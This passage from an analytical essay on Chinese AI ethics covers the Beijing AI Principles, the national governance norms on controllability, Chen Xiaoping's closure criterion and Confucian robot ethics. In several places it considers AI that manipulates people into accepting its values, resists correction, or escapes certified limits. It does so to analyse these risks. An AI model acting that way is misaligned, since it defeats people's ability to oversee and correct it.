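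A simple model shows what is at stake when both sides adapt. Suppose people stand at 0 on some question of value and an AI stands at 10. Each year people move a fraction p of the remaining gap towards the AI, and the AI moves a fraction q towards them. They end up at

10 × p / (p + q).

The side that adapts more slowly ends up closer to where it started. If people start at 0 and the AI starts at 10, and each year people close 1% of the gap while the AI closes 9%, they meet at 1. If the rates are reversed, they meet at 9.

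Zeng says that an evolving AI can adapt easily while human minds change slowly. He considers this a difficulty because it makes aligning people with the future even harder than aligning AI with people. In the model, slow change protects people, but only if the AI is willing to change. A superintelligence that did not want to change could hold its position and persuade people to change faster, and the result would look like agreement.

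The 2025 paper contains a partial safeguard against this. It combines "external oversight", in which people keep the final decision and use automated tools to help them evaluate and correct the AI, with "intrinsic" alignment. The intrinsic part relies on the AI using self-awareness and empathy to work out what people intend, and putting their well-being first. Because people keep the final decision, they can refuse a change in values, which gives them more protection than the 2023 principles did. They could still be persuaded to approve a bad change, and they would need a way to enforce a refusal against a system more capable than themselves.

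Zeng's hope for a superintelligence with its own moral sense is compatible with the temporary ban he discussed with China Daily in 2026. He thinks a safe superintelligence needs a moral sense, and his own robots have reached only "very initial" altruism, so he has good reason to want more time.

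## The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

The Harmonious AI Principles had come from Yi Zeng's research group. In 2019 he led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, which much larger organisations were willing to support. BAAI released the text on 25 May.

Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance lists the supporters in its *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Tsinghua University, Peking University, the CAS institutes of Automation and Computing Technology, and an industry alliance endorsed the text the same day. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the alliance's members. An alliance's endorsement commits a member to less than its own signature would, though many accounts list the three companies as direct backers.

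"Beijing" in the title means the city, not the national government. The news site TechNode noted that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed the text, but thought the science ministry, which backs BAAI, had very likely approved it. On 17 June the national AI governance committee, which is under that ministry, released eight principles of its own. Zeng helped write both documents, and some web pages confuse them. The ministry did not treat them equally. At BAAI's first conference that October, vice-minister Li Meng cited the committee's principles as showing China's basic attitude to responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

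Zeng told Xinhua that the Beijing text showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". The English version supports this, since Baidu and Tencent had mostly explained their ideas on AI ethics in Chinese, to Chinese audiences. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp (2019), who worked from the Chinese original, found no significant difference between the versions apart from some mistranslations. Greentfrapp also suspected from the general wording that the drafters had not put in much effort.

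### Fifteen principles in three groups

| Group | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good | benefits for all people and the environment |
| | For Humanity | respect for human values, interests and rights |
| | Be Responsible | attention to ethical, legal and social risks, and action to reduce them |
| | Control Risks | more mature, robust, reliable and controllable systems |
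| | Be Ethical | fairness, transparency and records that others can audit |
| | Be Diverse and Inclusive | benefits for people whom AI would easily neglect |
| | Open and Share | open platforms and no monopolies of data |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly | users who understand the system and its effects |
| | Informed-consent | consent, and a way to withdraw one's data or leave the service |
| | Education and Training | help in adapting to AI, including emotionally |
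| Governance | Optimizing Employment | caution where AI may affect many jobs |
| | Harmony and Cooperation | joint governance across fields and borders |
| | Adaptation and Moderation | rules that keep pace with AI without hindering its proper use |
| | Subdivision and Implementation | detailed guidelines for each field |
| | Long-term Planning | research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence |

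The drafters did not rank the principles, although some of them can conflict. A laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to download follows Open and Share. If it later finds a dangerous flaw, it cannot recall the copies, so it has less of the control it needs to follow Control Risks.

### The four principles that bear on alignment

**For Humanity** is the principle closest to a call for alignment. Under it, AI research should "conform to human values as well as the overall interests of mankind", and respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. greentfrapp read this as a demand for alignment with human ethics. That reading is generous, because the sentence covers how people conduct research and development rather than how the resulting systems behave. A company could choose only worthy projects and still sell a robot like the one that threw away its owner's manuscript while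 tidying.

The principle also leaves open whose values count and what happens when the overall interest conflicts with someone's rights. Suppose a city wants to track everyone's phone to slow an epidemic. Officials could appeal to the interests of mankind, and residents could appeal to their privacy, but the principle requires only that developers "sufficiently" respect that privacy.

The last sentence, which forbids using AI to "against, utilize or harm human beings", is garbled in English. "Against" presumably means "target". "Utilize" is probably *liyong* (利用), which can mean to use or to exploit. "Exploit" makes better sense, because a ban on using people would prohibit even software that schedules nurses' shifts.

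The Beijing AI Principles are more human-centred than one might expect from Zeng, who had criticised human-centred principles and wanted people to respect the privacy of machines. They give people no duties towards AI. In his slides of November 2020, Zeng listed them under "AI for Sustainable Development" and gave harmonious AI a separate label. He may have accepted a more conventional text to win wide support, or thought that duties to machines were not yet urgent.

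Under **Control Risks**, developers should keep improving the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of their systems to ensure "security" for the data, "safety and security" for the system and "safety" for its surroundings. The Chinese text presumably uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, all three times, and the translators chose sensibly between the two meanings.

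A developer could follow this principle by testing a system in unusual conditions, fixing what fails and giving the operator a way to stop it. The drafters did not define controllability or say how controllable a system must be before release. The four qualities can conflict. For example, a drone that keeps flying when someone jams its radio is more robust, but may be harder for its operator to call back.

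**Harmony and Cooperation** calls for people in different fields, organisations and countries to govern AI together and "avoid malicious AI race". The harmony is mostly among the people who govern AI. Zeng's "optimizing symbiosis", the mutual adaptation of people and AI, appears only as the philosophy that should guide their work, and readers who don't know his other writing would be unlikely to guess that it concerns relations with machines.

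The word "malicious" makes the warning weaker than it looks. Two laboratories with good intentions may both cut their safety tests because each fears that the other will release first. In the game used earlier to test Zhao Tingyang's principles, both states could race even if neither wished the other harm. A developer who accepts this principle should share experience of governance, but need not slow down or warn a rival about a dangerous result. OpenAI was more specific in its 2018 charter, which promised that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. Outsiders could tell if OpenAI broke this promise, even if they had little trust in it.

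The "Long-term Planning" principle encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence", AGI and superintelligence. "Augmented Intelligence" probably refers to people with machine-enhanced abilities, since a 2021 declaration on brain-computer interfaces that Zeng co-wrote uses almost the same phrase. The principle also calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

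The principle is notable mainly because it mentions superintelligence. Most of the sets of principles that Zeng's group had compared in 2018 did not, and the State Council's plan had been vague about the distant future. A developer could comply by funding some research. The drafters did not say what a design should contain, or what anyone should do if the research found that superintelligence could not be made safe. They also took no position on whether researchers should build strong AI at all, which Zhou Zhihua had told them not to do.

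The principle also does not require people to stay in charge. "Always" sets a very high standard for benefit, but a superintelligence that ruled kindly and protected nature would meet it.

### What a face-recognition engineer would have to change

Suppose an engineer in 2019 is about to deliver face-recognition gates to a wildlife park and has so far worked only on speed and accuracy. Of the Beijing AI Principles, the one on informed consent would change the product most. The park would have to tell its pass holders what the gates record and get their agreement. The engineer would need to build a function that deletes a visitor's face data on request, and the park would need to offer another way in, such as a card, for people who refuse.

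Under Control Risks, the engineer would also test the gates with printed photographs, protect the stored data and add a switch that lets staff open the gates by hand. Under Be Ethical, the engineer would keep records for an auditor. The park would train its staff and think carefully before replacing its ticket inspectors.

MERICS reports that a real park in Hangzhou introduced such a system and was sued by a visitor in 2019, in China's first civil lawsuit over face recognition. The visitor won. A system built as described might have avoided the dispute, but he had to go to court for a remedy because the Beijing principles gave him no one to complain to.

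Now suppose the police want the same software for a railway station, where it will compare every traveller with a list of 10,000 wanted people. Say the chance of wrongly matching a traveller with any one person on the list is one in a million for the majority and ten in a million for an ethnic minority, perhaps because the training data contained few minority faces. The chance that an innocent traveller sets off an alarm is

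1 − (1 − p)^10,000,

where p is the error rate for one comparison. This gives about 1% for the majority and 9.5% for the minority.

| Innocent travellers | Number | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | about 95 |
| Minority | 500 | about 48 |
| All | 10,000 | about 142 |

The minority makes up 5% of the travellers but accounts for a third of the false alarms, which the seemingly tolerable overall rate of 1.4% does not show. Under Be Ethical, a system should be "as fair as possible", so the engineer would have to measure each group separately and reduce the gap. The drafters set no limit on how large a gap may remain.

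TechNode reported that Chinese companies had struggled to recognize non-Han faces because they lacked data. Collecting more minority faces would reduce this bias, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build software that picks those people out of a crowd. If the police then asked an engineer for an alert whenever a Uyghur walked past, making the alert more accurate would not satisfy the principles. On a plain reading of "For Humanity" and "Be Ethical", the engineer should refuse. The police could answer that public order serves the overall interest, and the principles don't appoint anyone to settle the disagreement or to protect an engineer who loses the contract.

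Consent does not work well at the station either. Pass holders can read a form and choose a card, but travellers who need the train have no real way to refuse.

### Criticisms and replies

Foreign critics raised the surveillance problem within days. In early reactions collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Sherry Wong wrote that AI was already violating human rights in Xinjiang, the home region of most Uyghurs, and asked whether the principles were "just for AGI". The principles do not mention or exempt the police or the state, but nobody with the power to apply the principles to them had promised to do so.

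The conduct of some supporters strengthens this criticism. MERICS reports that Alibaba, a member of the alliance that endorsed the principles, developed software that can detect Uyghurs in images. Megvii, a face-recognition company and founding member of BAAI, has been associated with similar work. Megvii set up an ethics committee, but one of the members it listed said he had never joined.

GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019) concluded that the treatment of Uyghurs seemed to violate the fairness clauses in two other Chinese texts, an industry pledge and the national committee's principles. The Beijing principles also call for less discrimination, so the treatment probably violates them too.

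TechNode thought the drafters meant what they wrote, even though it found the principles hard to take seriously given how China was using AI. MERICS concludes that genuine concern for ethics exists alongside mass surveillance, and explains that the Chinese Communist Party sees no contradiction because it puts stability above individual privacy. MERICS's explanation supports the drafters' sincerity, but it makes the phrase "overall interests of mankind" more worrying, since the party claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective interest.

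Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese technology, drew attention to another phrase in the preamble, which calls for AI to support "a community of common destiny". This is an earlier English version of the Xi Jinping slogan that negotiators later kept out of the UNESCO recommendation. Foreign readers could reasonably wonder whether they were being invited to discuss ethics or to endorse Chinese foreign policy.

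Others found the list too familiar. An article from *MIT Technology Review*, reposted by EISMD, called it "remarkably similar" to Western frameworks, though it also described a surprising willingness in Chinese policy circles to discuss privacy and freedom. The law firm CMS (2019) also noted the resemblance. The similarity is not much of a fault, because a rule against biased software can be right without being original.

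Danit Gal, who had studied the Harmonious AI Principles, wrote the fullest defence in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta. Gal thought the resemblance helped refute the Western belief that China lacked a debate on AI ethics. She also found the text distinctive for its idea of "optimizing symbiosis", its practical approach and its long-term outlook, which she called unique among global principles. "Unusual" would be fairer, since the Asilomar principles had covered superintelligence in 2017 and OpenAI's charter was mostly about AGI. But the text compares well with the OECD's principles, which came out three days earlier. TechNode described those as bland and credited the Beijing drafters with acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

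Gal's praise for "detailed and action-oriented goals" is harder to accept. None of the fifteen principles sets a deadline or numerical target, or names a responsible office. TechNode, otherwise fairly positive, complained of "feel-good utterances" and wanted concrete examples. However, one of the principles, Subdivision and Implementation, calls for more detailed guidelines in particular fields, so it is fair to judge the drafters partly by what they produced next.

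### Children and foreign partners

BAAI already had a research centre on AI ethics, which Zeng directed. GESDA gives the centre's English name as "AI Ethics and Safety", while Tsinghua CISS gives it as "AI Ethics and Governance". In September 2020 BAAI released principles on AI for children, which Zeng wrote with Kang Sun and Enmeng Lu. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* lists 15 endorsers, including Xiaomi, Megvii and several education companies.

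The children's text is more specific, and a toy maker could check a talking doll against much of it, though none of it was binding. Under it, developers should tell children and parents clearly when they are dealing with a machine, and explain the system in terms that suit the child's age. Families should be able to refuse data collection and have data erased. Because children behave unpredictably and nobody yet knows how AI affects their minds, products for them should meet higher standards of reliability and controllability. It also calls for legal review and severe punishment for people who abuse AI to violate children's rights.

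The principles also say that AI should "help guide children to form sound and scientific values", so a machine would shape human values as well as follow them. The 2019 text had not raised this possibility. The drafters did not say who decides which values are sound, but they asked developers to respect children's own thoughts and let them express opinions freely, which gives some protection against an AI tutor that preaches.

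Zeng meanwhile built links with Cambridge. On 4 November 2019 he and the philosopher Huw Price launched a China-UK centre for AI ethics in Beijing, and Gal spoke at its first workshop, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019). This made her a sympathetic judge of his principles. The Chinese partner was his CAS institute, not BAAI, but BAAI worked with Cambridge researchers on a study that urged academics to help overcome cultural barriers to cooperation on AI ethics.

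About 150,000 people watched the online opening of BAAI's annual conference in June 2020, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's Foreign Affairs Office (*2020 BAAI Conference opens online*, 2020). The 2019 conference focused on technical research, and extreme risks became a major subject of BAAI's meetings only later.

In October 2023 Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, by then an adviser to BAAI, signed a joint statement on AI safety at Ditchley Park in England. According to Tsinghua AIR, the Western signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. BAAI initiated the next dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) describes it as China's first high-level closed-door forum on AI "security", which is again a translation of *anquan*.

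### The road to China's AI safety body

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park that Chinese officials attended. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark joined a safety panel, and several Chinese panellists responded warmly to the idea of a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues treat this response as the first sign that China might set one up. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month, and in September he showed a slide with a similar name at the United Nations. By then, groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's institute.

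The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, including BAAI, and its organisers described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its contact address is at Tsinghua, which Singer and colleagues consider its real centre. Its public champion was Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who had led work on a separate set of AI principles in 2019.

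The association's English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect the organisers adjusted the order to suit each audience. The researchers found no separate staff or budget, and no sign that the association itself tests models, whereas the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. Some of the association's members, including BAAI, do test models.

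A document that CnAISDA presented in Paris shows how far the discussion had moved since 2019. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to set early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. Thresholds give people a point at which to act, which Long-term Planning lacked, but the association had not yet set any.

The conflict between openness and control also remained unresolved. In an article about the launch, Fu defended open-source AI against Bengio, who had warned that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that criminals might misuse open models more easily but argued that openness helps people find faults. Her argument is strongest for faults that developers can repair before anyone exploits them.

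Some of the same people and institutions were involved in both the Beijing principles and CnAISDA. By 2025 Zeng and BAAI had spent six years discussing AGI with foreign researchers, and they were ready to take part when the government wanted a body that could represent China abroad. But it would be an overstatement to say that the principles led to CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues date the first significant appearance of catastrophic risk in Chinese policy to 2021, and they give much of the credit for the association to the foreign institutes and to well-connected people at Tsinghua.

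## What “controllable” meant: the national principles and Chen Xiaoping's closure criterion

The Beijing AI Principles and the national AI governance committee both called for controllable systems without defining the word. Chinese officials and engineers in these years used it to mean different things: that a machine responded reliably to its operators, that China controlled the technology behind it, that people had the right to stop it, or that engineers knew the conditions under which it would work. A self-driving bus could be controllable in any one of these senses but not the others.

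### The principles of June 2019

*Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) describes the committee as a group of AI and policy specialists from universities and research institutes. Its chairman was Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. The eight principles cover harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance". AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, lists them as a central government measure in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The entry calls them "aspirational", which is fair, since they contain no penalties or deadlines.

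Under the fifth principle, AI systems should "continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" and gradually become open to audit, supervision and tracing (translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, 2019). For example, a bus company might record why each self-driving bus braked, and fit a remote stop that still works when the main computer fails. Like the Beijing drafters, the committee set no minimum standard, so a company could put a barely controllable bus on the road and comply by improving it later.

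The last part of the same principle seems to use "control" to mean testing and supervising AI, rather than an operator's ability to stop it. The official English version, reproduced by the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls for "safety assessment and control capacities", where DigiChina has "security assessment and management capabilities". Li Renhan, a member of the committee, apparently had supervision in mind when he told Zhang that AI was less "uncontrollable or mystical" than some people think. He wanted regulators to steer AI in the right direction and leave it room to grow.

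Regulators can control an industry in this way even if nobody can predict what a single product will do, because they can ban the product. But the ban comes too late if the product does serious harm first.

The eighth principle, agile governance, has the same limitation. Under it, those who govern AI should promote orderly innovation, look for risks as they arise and keep improving their methods. This works well for faults that engineers can repair, such as a bus that brakes too late for cyclists, because a regulator can order an update. It works less well for a mistake that nobody can undo, such as releasing a system that resists correction.

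The committee partly allowed for this by asking, under the same principle, for continuing research into the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" ("higher level of AI in the future" in the official English version). The Beijing text had named AGI and superintelligence, and Yi Zeng helped write both documents, so the committee presumably knew of the more specific terms. One advantage of the vaguer phrase is that a company can't escape it by arguing that its product isn't AGI. But the phrase also covers small improvements, so a ministry could study a slightly better speech recogniser and say it had followed the principle.

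### Command of the technology

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, used "controllable" in its national sense in a white paper translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019). CAICT wanted "secure and controllable" development of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms. It described China's AI industry as an upside-down triangle, with many applications resting on weak foundations, and called the result a "stranglehold" problem. In this sense, a bus with Chinese chips and software would be controllable even if its makers could not explain why it had swerved.

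CAICT also used "controllable" in other senses. In the same white paper, it wanted supervisors to keep the effects of new technology on industry and society "within the controllable range", and it called for AI to be more consistent with human values. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (July 2021) treated controllability as one quality of a trustworthy system, beside transparency and explainability, and recommended a cautious approach to AGI research.

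This vocabulary can be confusing, as the 2021 paper on strong AI by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues shows. It appeared in a group of articles on AI security and "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*) development, a phrase in which "autonomous" refers to the goal of China relying on its own technology. In the paper's abstract, "autonomous" describes a machine's consciousness, and Gao and his colleagues list the uncontrollability of that consciousness as a source of danger.

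### The right to stop a machine

On 25 September 2021 the committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) released its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which contain 6 basic requirements and 18 specific ones. The fourth basic requirement is meant to keep AI "always under human control" and includes the rights to refuse an AI service and to leave or halt it at any time.

This is closer to the control problem than anything in the 2019 principles, because it concerns who has authority over the machine. A bus could be reliable and explainable even if nobody on board could refuse its decisions.

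The committee gave these rights to 人类 (*renlei*), or humankind, without specifying users or operators. A passenger who feels unsafe may want to halt the bus, while an operator in the company's control room may want to keep it moving so that it doesn't block an ambulance. Both are human, so the norm does not settle who decides.

The committee's verb for halting a system, 中止, is also milder than it might appear in English. It means to suspend or break off, while its homophone 终止 means to end something for good. The right to suspend a system would cover an emergency stop, but it does not clearly entitle anyone to shut the system down permanently.

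A person may also have the right to stop a machine but be unable to do so in time. Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* ("AI ethics regulation in China"), blame accidents with driver-assistance systems on the combination of exaggerated claims about the systems and drivers who give up control. Suppose a safety driver has been reading for an hour when the bus signals for help. The driver might need five seconds to understand the situation, and at 50 kilometres an hour the bus travels about 70 metres in that time.

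The specific norms say that developers should make systems more controllable and gradually make them verifiable and predictable. The 2019 principles did not list those last two qualities. Suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI, label what it can and cannot do, and make its AI mode easy to exit. They should also monitor their systems, prepare emergency and compensation plans, and be ready at any time to help others intervene lawfully, so a bus company would need trained staff on call as well as a button.

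The norms apply to individuals, companies and other institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI. Managing includes making policy, allocating resources and supervising, so the norms cover officials. A separate article forbids them to use their power improperly. But the norms contain no penalties and no procedure for complaints. The committee interprets them and guides their implementation, and other bodies "may" write more detailed rules.

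The committee also did not explain what "under human control" requires, and later writers have not agreed on it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two dimensions of the term. A system may stop working according to set rules or human wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. A bus that takes a wrong turn but still stops when someone presses the stop button has failed only in the first way. If the bus keeps to its route and timetable but the button no longer works, the failure is only of the second kind, and it may go unnoticed until there is an emergency.

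### Chen Xiaoping's ethics system

Chen Xiaoping approached control as an engineer. He directs the University of Science and Technology of China's robotics laboratory, which built the service robot KeJia. In Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019), he said that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence had asked him to set up a committee to draft the guidelines. He thought AI needed them partly because many of its applications, unlike other technologies, could act autonomously.

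Chen wanted ethics to reach products, so he proposed a system with three levels, described in Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019). The top level is the basic mission of AI, which should stay the same for a long time. The second is ethical rules that follow from the mission. The third is compulsory codes of practice for particular applications, including technical norms, product standards and industry regulation. For the bus, the mission might be to improve people's lives, and a rule might require that passengers can always get out safely. A code could then require the doors to open within three seconds of someone pressing the emergency button, which an inspector could measure directly, unlike the mission.

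In a December 2019 article, Chen discussed three public fears about AI. Hou (2022) summarises the article in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the current state of AI ethics research in China").

- **AI comes to rule people.** Chen saw no firm evidence that this would happen and ruled it out in the short term. In the long term people had to face the risk, but through scientific research rather than speculation.
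- **Immature AI harms its users,** for example by leaking private data. Chen accepted that this was already happening because the science, the industry and its regulators had not caught up. He thought only further development could solve such problems, and that slowing the industry would just delay the solutions.
- **AI takes jobs faster than people can find new ones.** Chen replied that many repetitive jobs went against human nature and that companies already struggled to fill them.

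His answer to the second fear is too optimistic. Engineers often learn to fix a product by selling it, but a person whose medical records have leaked can't make them private again. Chen's own system would also delay some products, at least until they met its compulsory codes.

Chen also thought that AI ethics should encourage AI to do good as well as prevent it from doing harm. In *Artificial Intelligence: Applicability, risk analysis, and innovation mode upgrading* (Chen 2021), he traced many ethical risks to ordinary commercial innovation, which he associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter. He proposed "Gong-Yi innovation" (公义创新), which gives weight to social as well as economic benefit, and used care for the elderly as his main example. A standard alone would not have satisfied him, partly because a company could meet every safety code and still ignore old people who cannot pay.

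### Closed and open tasks

Chen's most distinctive contribution is closure (封闭性, *fengbixing*), a test of where people can rely on existing AI. A task is closed if a finite model, or a finite and representative set of data, covers everything that matters to it, and open if something important can always turn up outside the model or the data. The same robot arm may therefore have a closed task in one building and an open task in another.

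Go is closed because a finite model covers it. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. No computer could list them all, but the rules determine which moves are legal in each and who has won at the end, and nothing outside the board affects the result.

Chen discussed AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without records of human games. Its designers supplied the rules, the 362 possible moves (one for each point on the board, plus a pass) and the definition of a win, and it then played 29 million games against itself. Chen concluded from closure that the impressive abilities of existing AI come partly from autonomous learning and partly from people having found or made a closed setting.

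A data set can do the same job in a fenced factory cell. Suppose a robot has to pick four kinds of metal part off a conveyor belt under constant lighting, and its camera needs to distinguish 72 angles and 20 positions for each part. A technician could collect the required 4 × 72 × 20 = 5,760 pictures in a few days. The fence keeps out people, sunlight and stray objects, and the robot stops if anyone opens the gate. The fence is as important as the software, because without it the pictures would no longer cover everything that matters.

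A city street is open because no list of its features is ever complete. Suppose engineers describe it by 30 yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness, a cyclist ahead or roadworks. These have 2^30 combinations, slightly more than a billion, which is far fewer than the positions in Go. But a mattress may fall off a lorry, or a police officer may use a torch to wave a bus through a red light, and the list may include neither. Closure therefore depends less on the size of a task than on whether people can say in advance what belongs to it.

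An operator can meet the criterion by improving the machine or by simplifying its surroundings. The bus company, for example, could run its first buses in a fenced lane with no crossings. It would lose some of the advantages of a bus but have far fewer situations to prepare for.

Closure also depends on what counts as "everything that matters". The robot that threw away a half-finished manuscript worked in a single room. Its makers could have given it a perfect model of every object there, but that model would still have left out how much the manuscript was worth to its owner. Chen recognised this kind of gap. He blamed problems such as the loss of privacy partly on "ethical non-closedness" in traditional design, along with codes of practice that lag behind and a poor ability to predict long-term effects.

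Robots that show emotion are a hard case for designers. Hou reports that in experiments with Jiajia, an interactive robot from Chen's university, people clearly felt that it was neither a person nor a thing. Chen thought that many people would not care whether such a robot's feelings were real, and he asked whether society should accept this or correct it. Even if a designer tests every sentence the robot says and its speech is closed in Chen's sense, the relationship may remain open, because the designer may not know how a lonely person will come to depend on the robot.

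### Who certifies closure

The criterion can restrain anyone only if somebody other than the seller decides whether a task is closed. Chen's three levels suggest making this decision in the compulsory codes for each application, but they do not specify who should inspect or what should count as proof. A company knows its own setting best, but it also has a reason to call that setting closed, and it can always do so by leaving awkward factors off the list.

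An inspector could check a finite model of a game fairly easily. A data set is harder to check, because the inspector has to judge what is missing from it. One method is to sample new scenes at random from the real setting and look for anything the data do not cover. If the data fully cover *n* independent scenes, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of all scenes contain something the data miss.

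Suppose the inspector examines 300,000 street scenes and finds nothing new. The rate of surprises is then probably below 1 in 100,000. But if 1,000 buses each pass through 10,000 scenes a day, they pass through 10 million in total and could still face up to 100 surprises daily. The inspector would also have to assume that the street stays the same, although the city may introduce electric scooters the following month.

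Certification would therefore have to cover a particular system in a particular place, and lapse when either changed. The seriousness of an error needs its own assessment, because a hundred surprises a day might be acceptable for a parcel-sorting machine but not for a fleet of buses.

### General-purpose models

Chen's closure criterion is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, which became important just after he proposed it. Their makers want people to use them for any task, so nobody can write down everything that matters or collect data that represent every future request. On a strict reading, these models fail the criterion in nearly all their uses.

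People successfully use general models for a wide range of work in settings that nobody has closed. Chen's statement that existing AI requires closed settings is therefore too strong as a claim about what AI can do, though it holds up better as a claim about what engineers can guarantee. Teng, Wang and Wang (2022), in *通用模型的伦理与治理* ("Ethics and governance of general models"), list uncertainty, truthfulness and reliability among the main ethical challenges of such models. One would expect these problems in a system that often works outside any setting its makers have checked.

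Engineers can sometimes close a model's actions while leaving its conversation open. A bank might let customers write anything to an assistant but allow it only four actions: showing a balance, blocking a card, booking an appointment or calling a clerk. The model may still misinterpret a request and block the wrong card, or give bad advice. But it can't transfer money if the bank enforces the limit outside the model. A general-purpose agent that can use a browser and write and run programs has no such short list, and restricting it to even a longer one would make it less useful.

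The criterion is weaker still against a machine that tries to escape its limits. Chen's test compares a task with its setting and takes the setting as given. That is reasonable for a robot arm, which has no concept of the fence around it. A much more capable system could get around the fence, as it could get around Zhao Tingyang's bomb, and the task would then be open even though an inspector had certified it as closed.

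## Confucian accounts of moral machines and the claim of a Chinese outlook on AI

Chen Xiaoping wanted people to rely on AI for tasks where they could specify in advance what mattered. Philosophers who drew on Confucius also wanted to limit what a machine does, but by giving it a social role and its duties, such as those of a good nurse or driver. People often confuse these proposals about how machines should behave with the claim that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions make the Chinese less afraid of AI. Either could be right without the other, since a robot designed on Confucian principles might work well even in a country where everyone feared it.

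### Seven rules for a Confucian robot

In Confucian ethics, people's duties depend largely on their relationships with one another. A daughter, a minister and a friend have different duties, and becoming a good person means learning to fulfil them well. The proposals about machines rely mainly on three virtues. *Ren* (仁), or humaneness, means caring about others and helping them become better people. *Zhong* (忠) is loyalty. *Shu* (恕), or reciprocity, means not doing to others what one would not want oneself.

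JeeLoo Liu (2023), a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, turned these virtues into rules for robots in *Confucian robotic ethics*. She had proposed three such rules in 2017 and now listed seven. She reads *zhong* as loyalty to a role rather than to a superior. One of her examples is Ziwen, a prime minister whom Confucius praised. He took office three times without showing joy, lost it three times without resentment, and always explained his policies to his successor. A robot with this virtue would do its own job and leave other people's jobs alone. Liu thinks this matters most for very capable machines and that building a "universal robot" would be a mistake.

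*Shu* is harder to build in, because a robot has no wants of its own to consult. Liu would therefore give the robot a ranking of human preferences, an idea she adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and let it learn from experience. She prefers the negative form of the rule to the Christian "do unto others" because people agree more about what they dislike than about what they want.

Suppose an 82-year-old woman with heart disease refuses her evening tablet because it makes her dizzy. She understands the risk of skipping it, but her son tells the care robot to crush the tablet into her soup.

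| Virtue behind the rule | What the robot must do | With the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Put its assigned role first | Depends on how someone has described the role |
| Reciprocity | Avoid what people would most dislike, if it has other options | Give no secret dose; ask why she refuses and call the doctor |
| Trustworthiness | Speak and act in a trustworthy way | Do not hide the tablet or tell the son that she took it |
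| Righteousness | Fit its decision to the situation | Treat one missed tablet differently from an emergency |
| Humility | Speak and behave humbly | Do not scold either of them |
| Respect | Respect the task and the other person | Take her dizziness and the son's worry seriously |
| Humaneness | Help people to improve morally, within the rules on loyalty and reciprocity; refuse to help with wrongdoing | Decline to deceive her; help the son talk to her |

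The most natural result is that the robot leaves the tablet, tells the son it has done so, and reports the dizziness. A good human nurse would probably do the same.

The rules protect the patient less firmly than this suggests. The trustworthiness rule does not ban lying, since Liu thinks a virtuous person sometimes lies, and the son could argue that this is such an occasion. Under the preference ranking, whether the patient's refusal prevails also depends on scores and probabilities. Suppose the designers score a secret dose at −5 and a heart attack at −100. If missing one tablet adds a 1% chance of an attack, the expected score for missing it is −1, so the secret dose is worse. After a week without tablets, the added chance might be 10%, which gives an expected score of −10 and makes the secret dose the better option.

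Liu generally wants robots to do nothing when acting and not acting would both do harm, so her robot might not give the patient the soup. But she makes an exception for duty. In the trolley problem, her robot pulls the lever if it is driving the trolley and does nothing if it is only passing by. A care robot has a duty to give medicine, so its position resembles the driver's. A rule that competent patients may refuse treatment would settle the matter, but Liu does not have one. Zhao Tingyang told his critics in Berlin that Chinese philosophy should adopt a concept of individual autonomy, and the rules for a robot nurse would need that concept too.

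### The comparison with Asimov's laws

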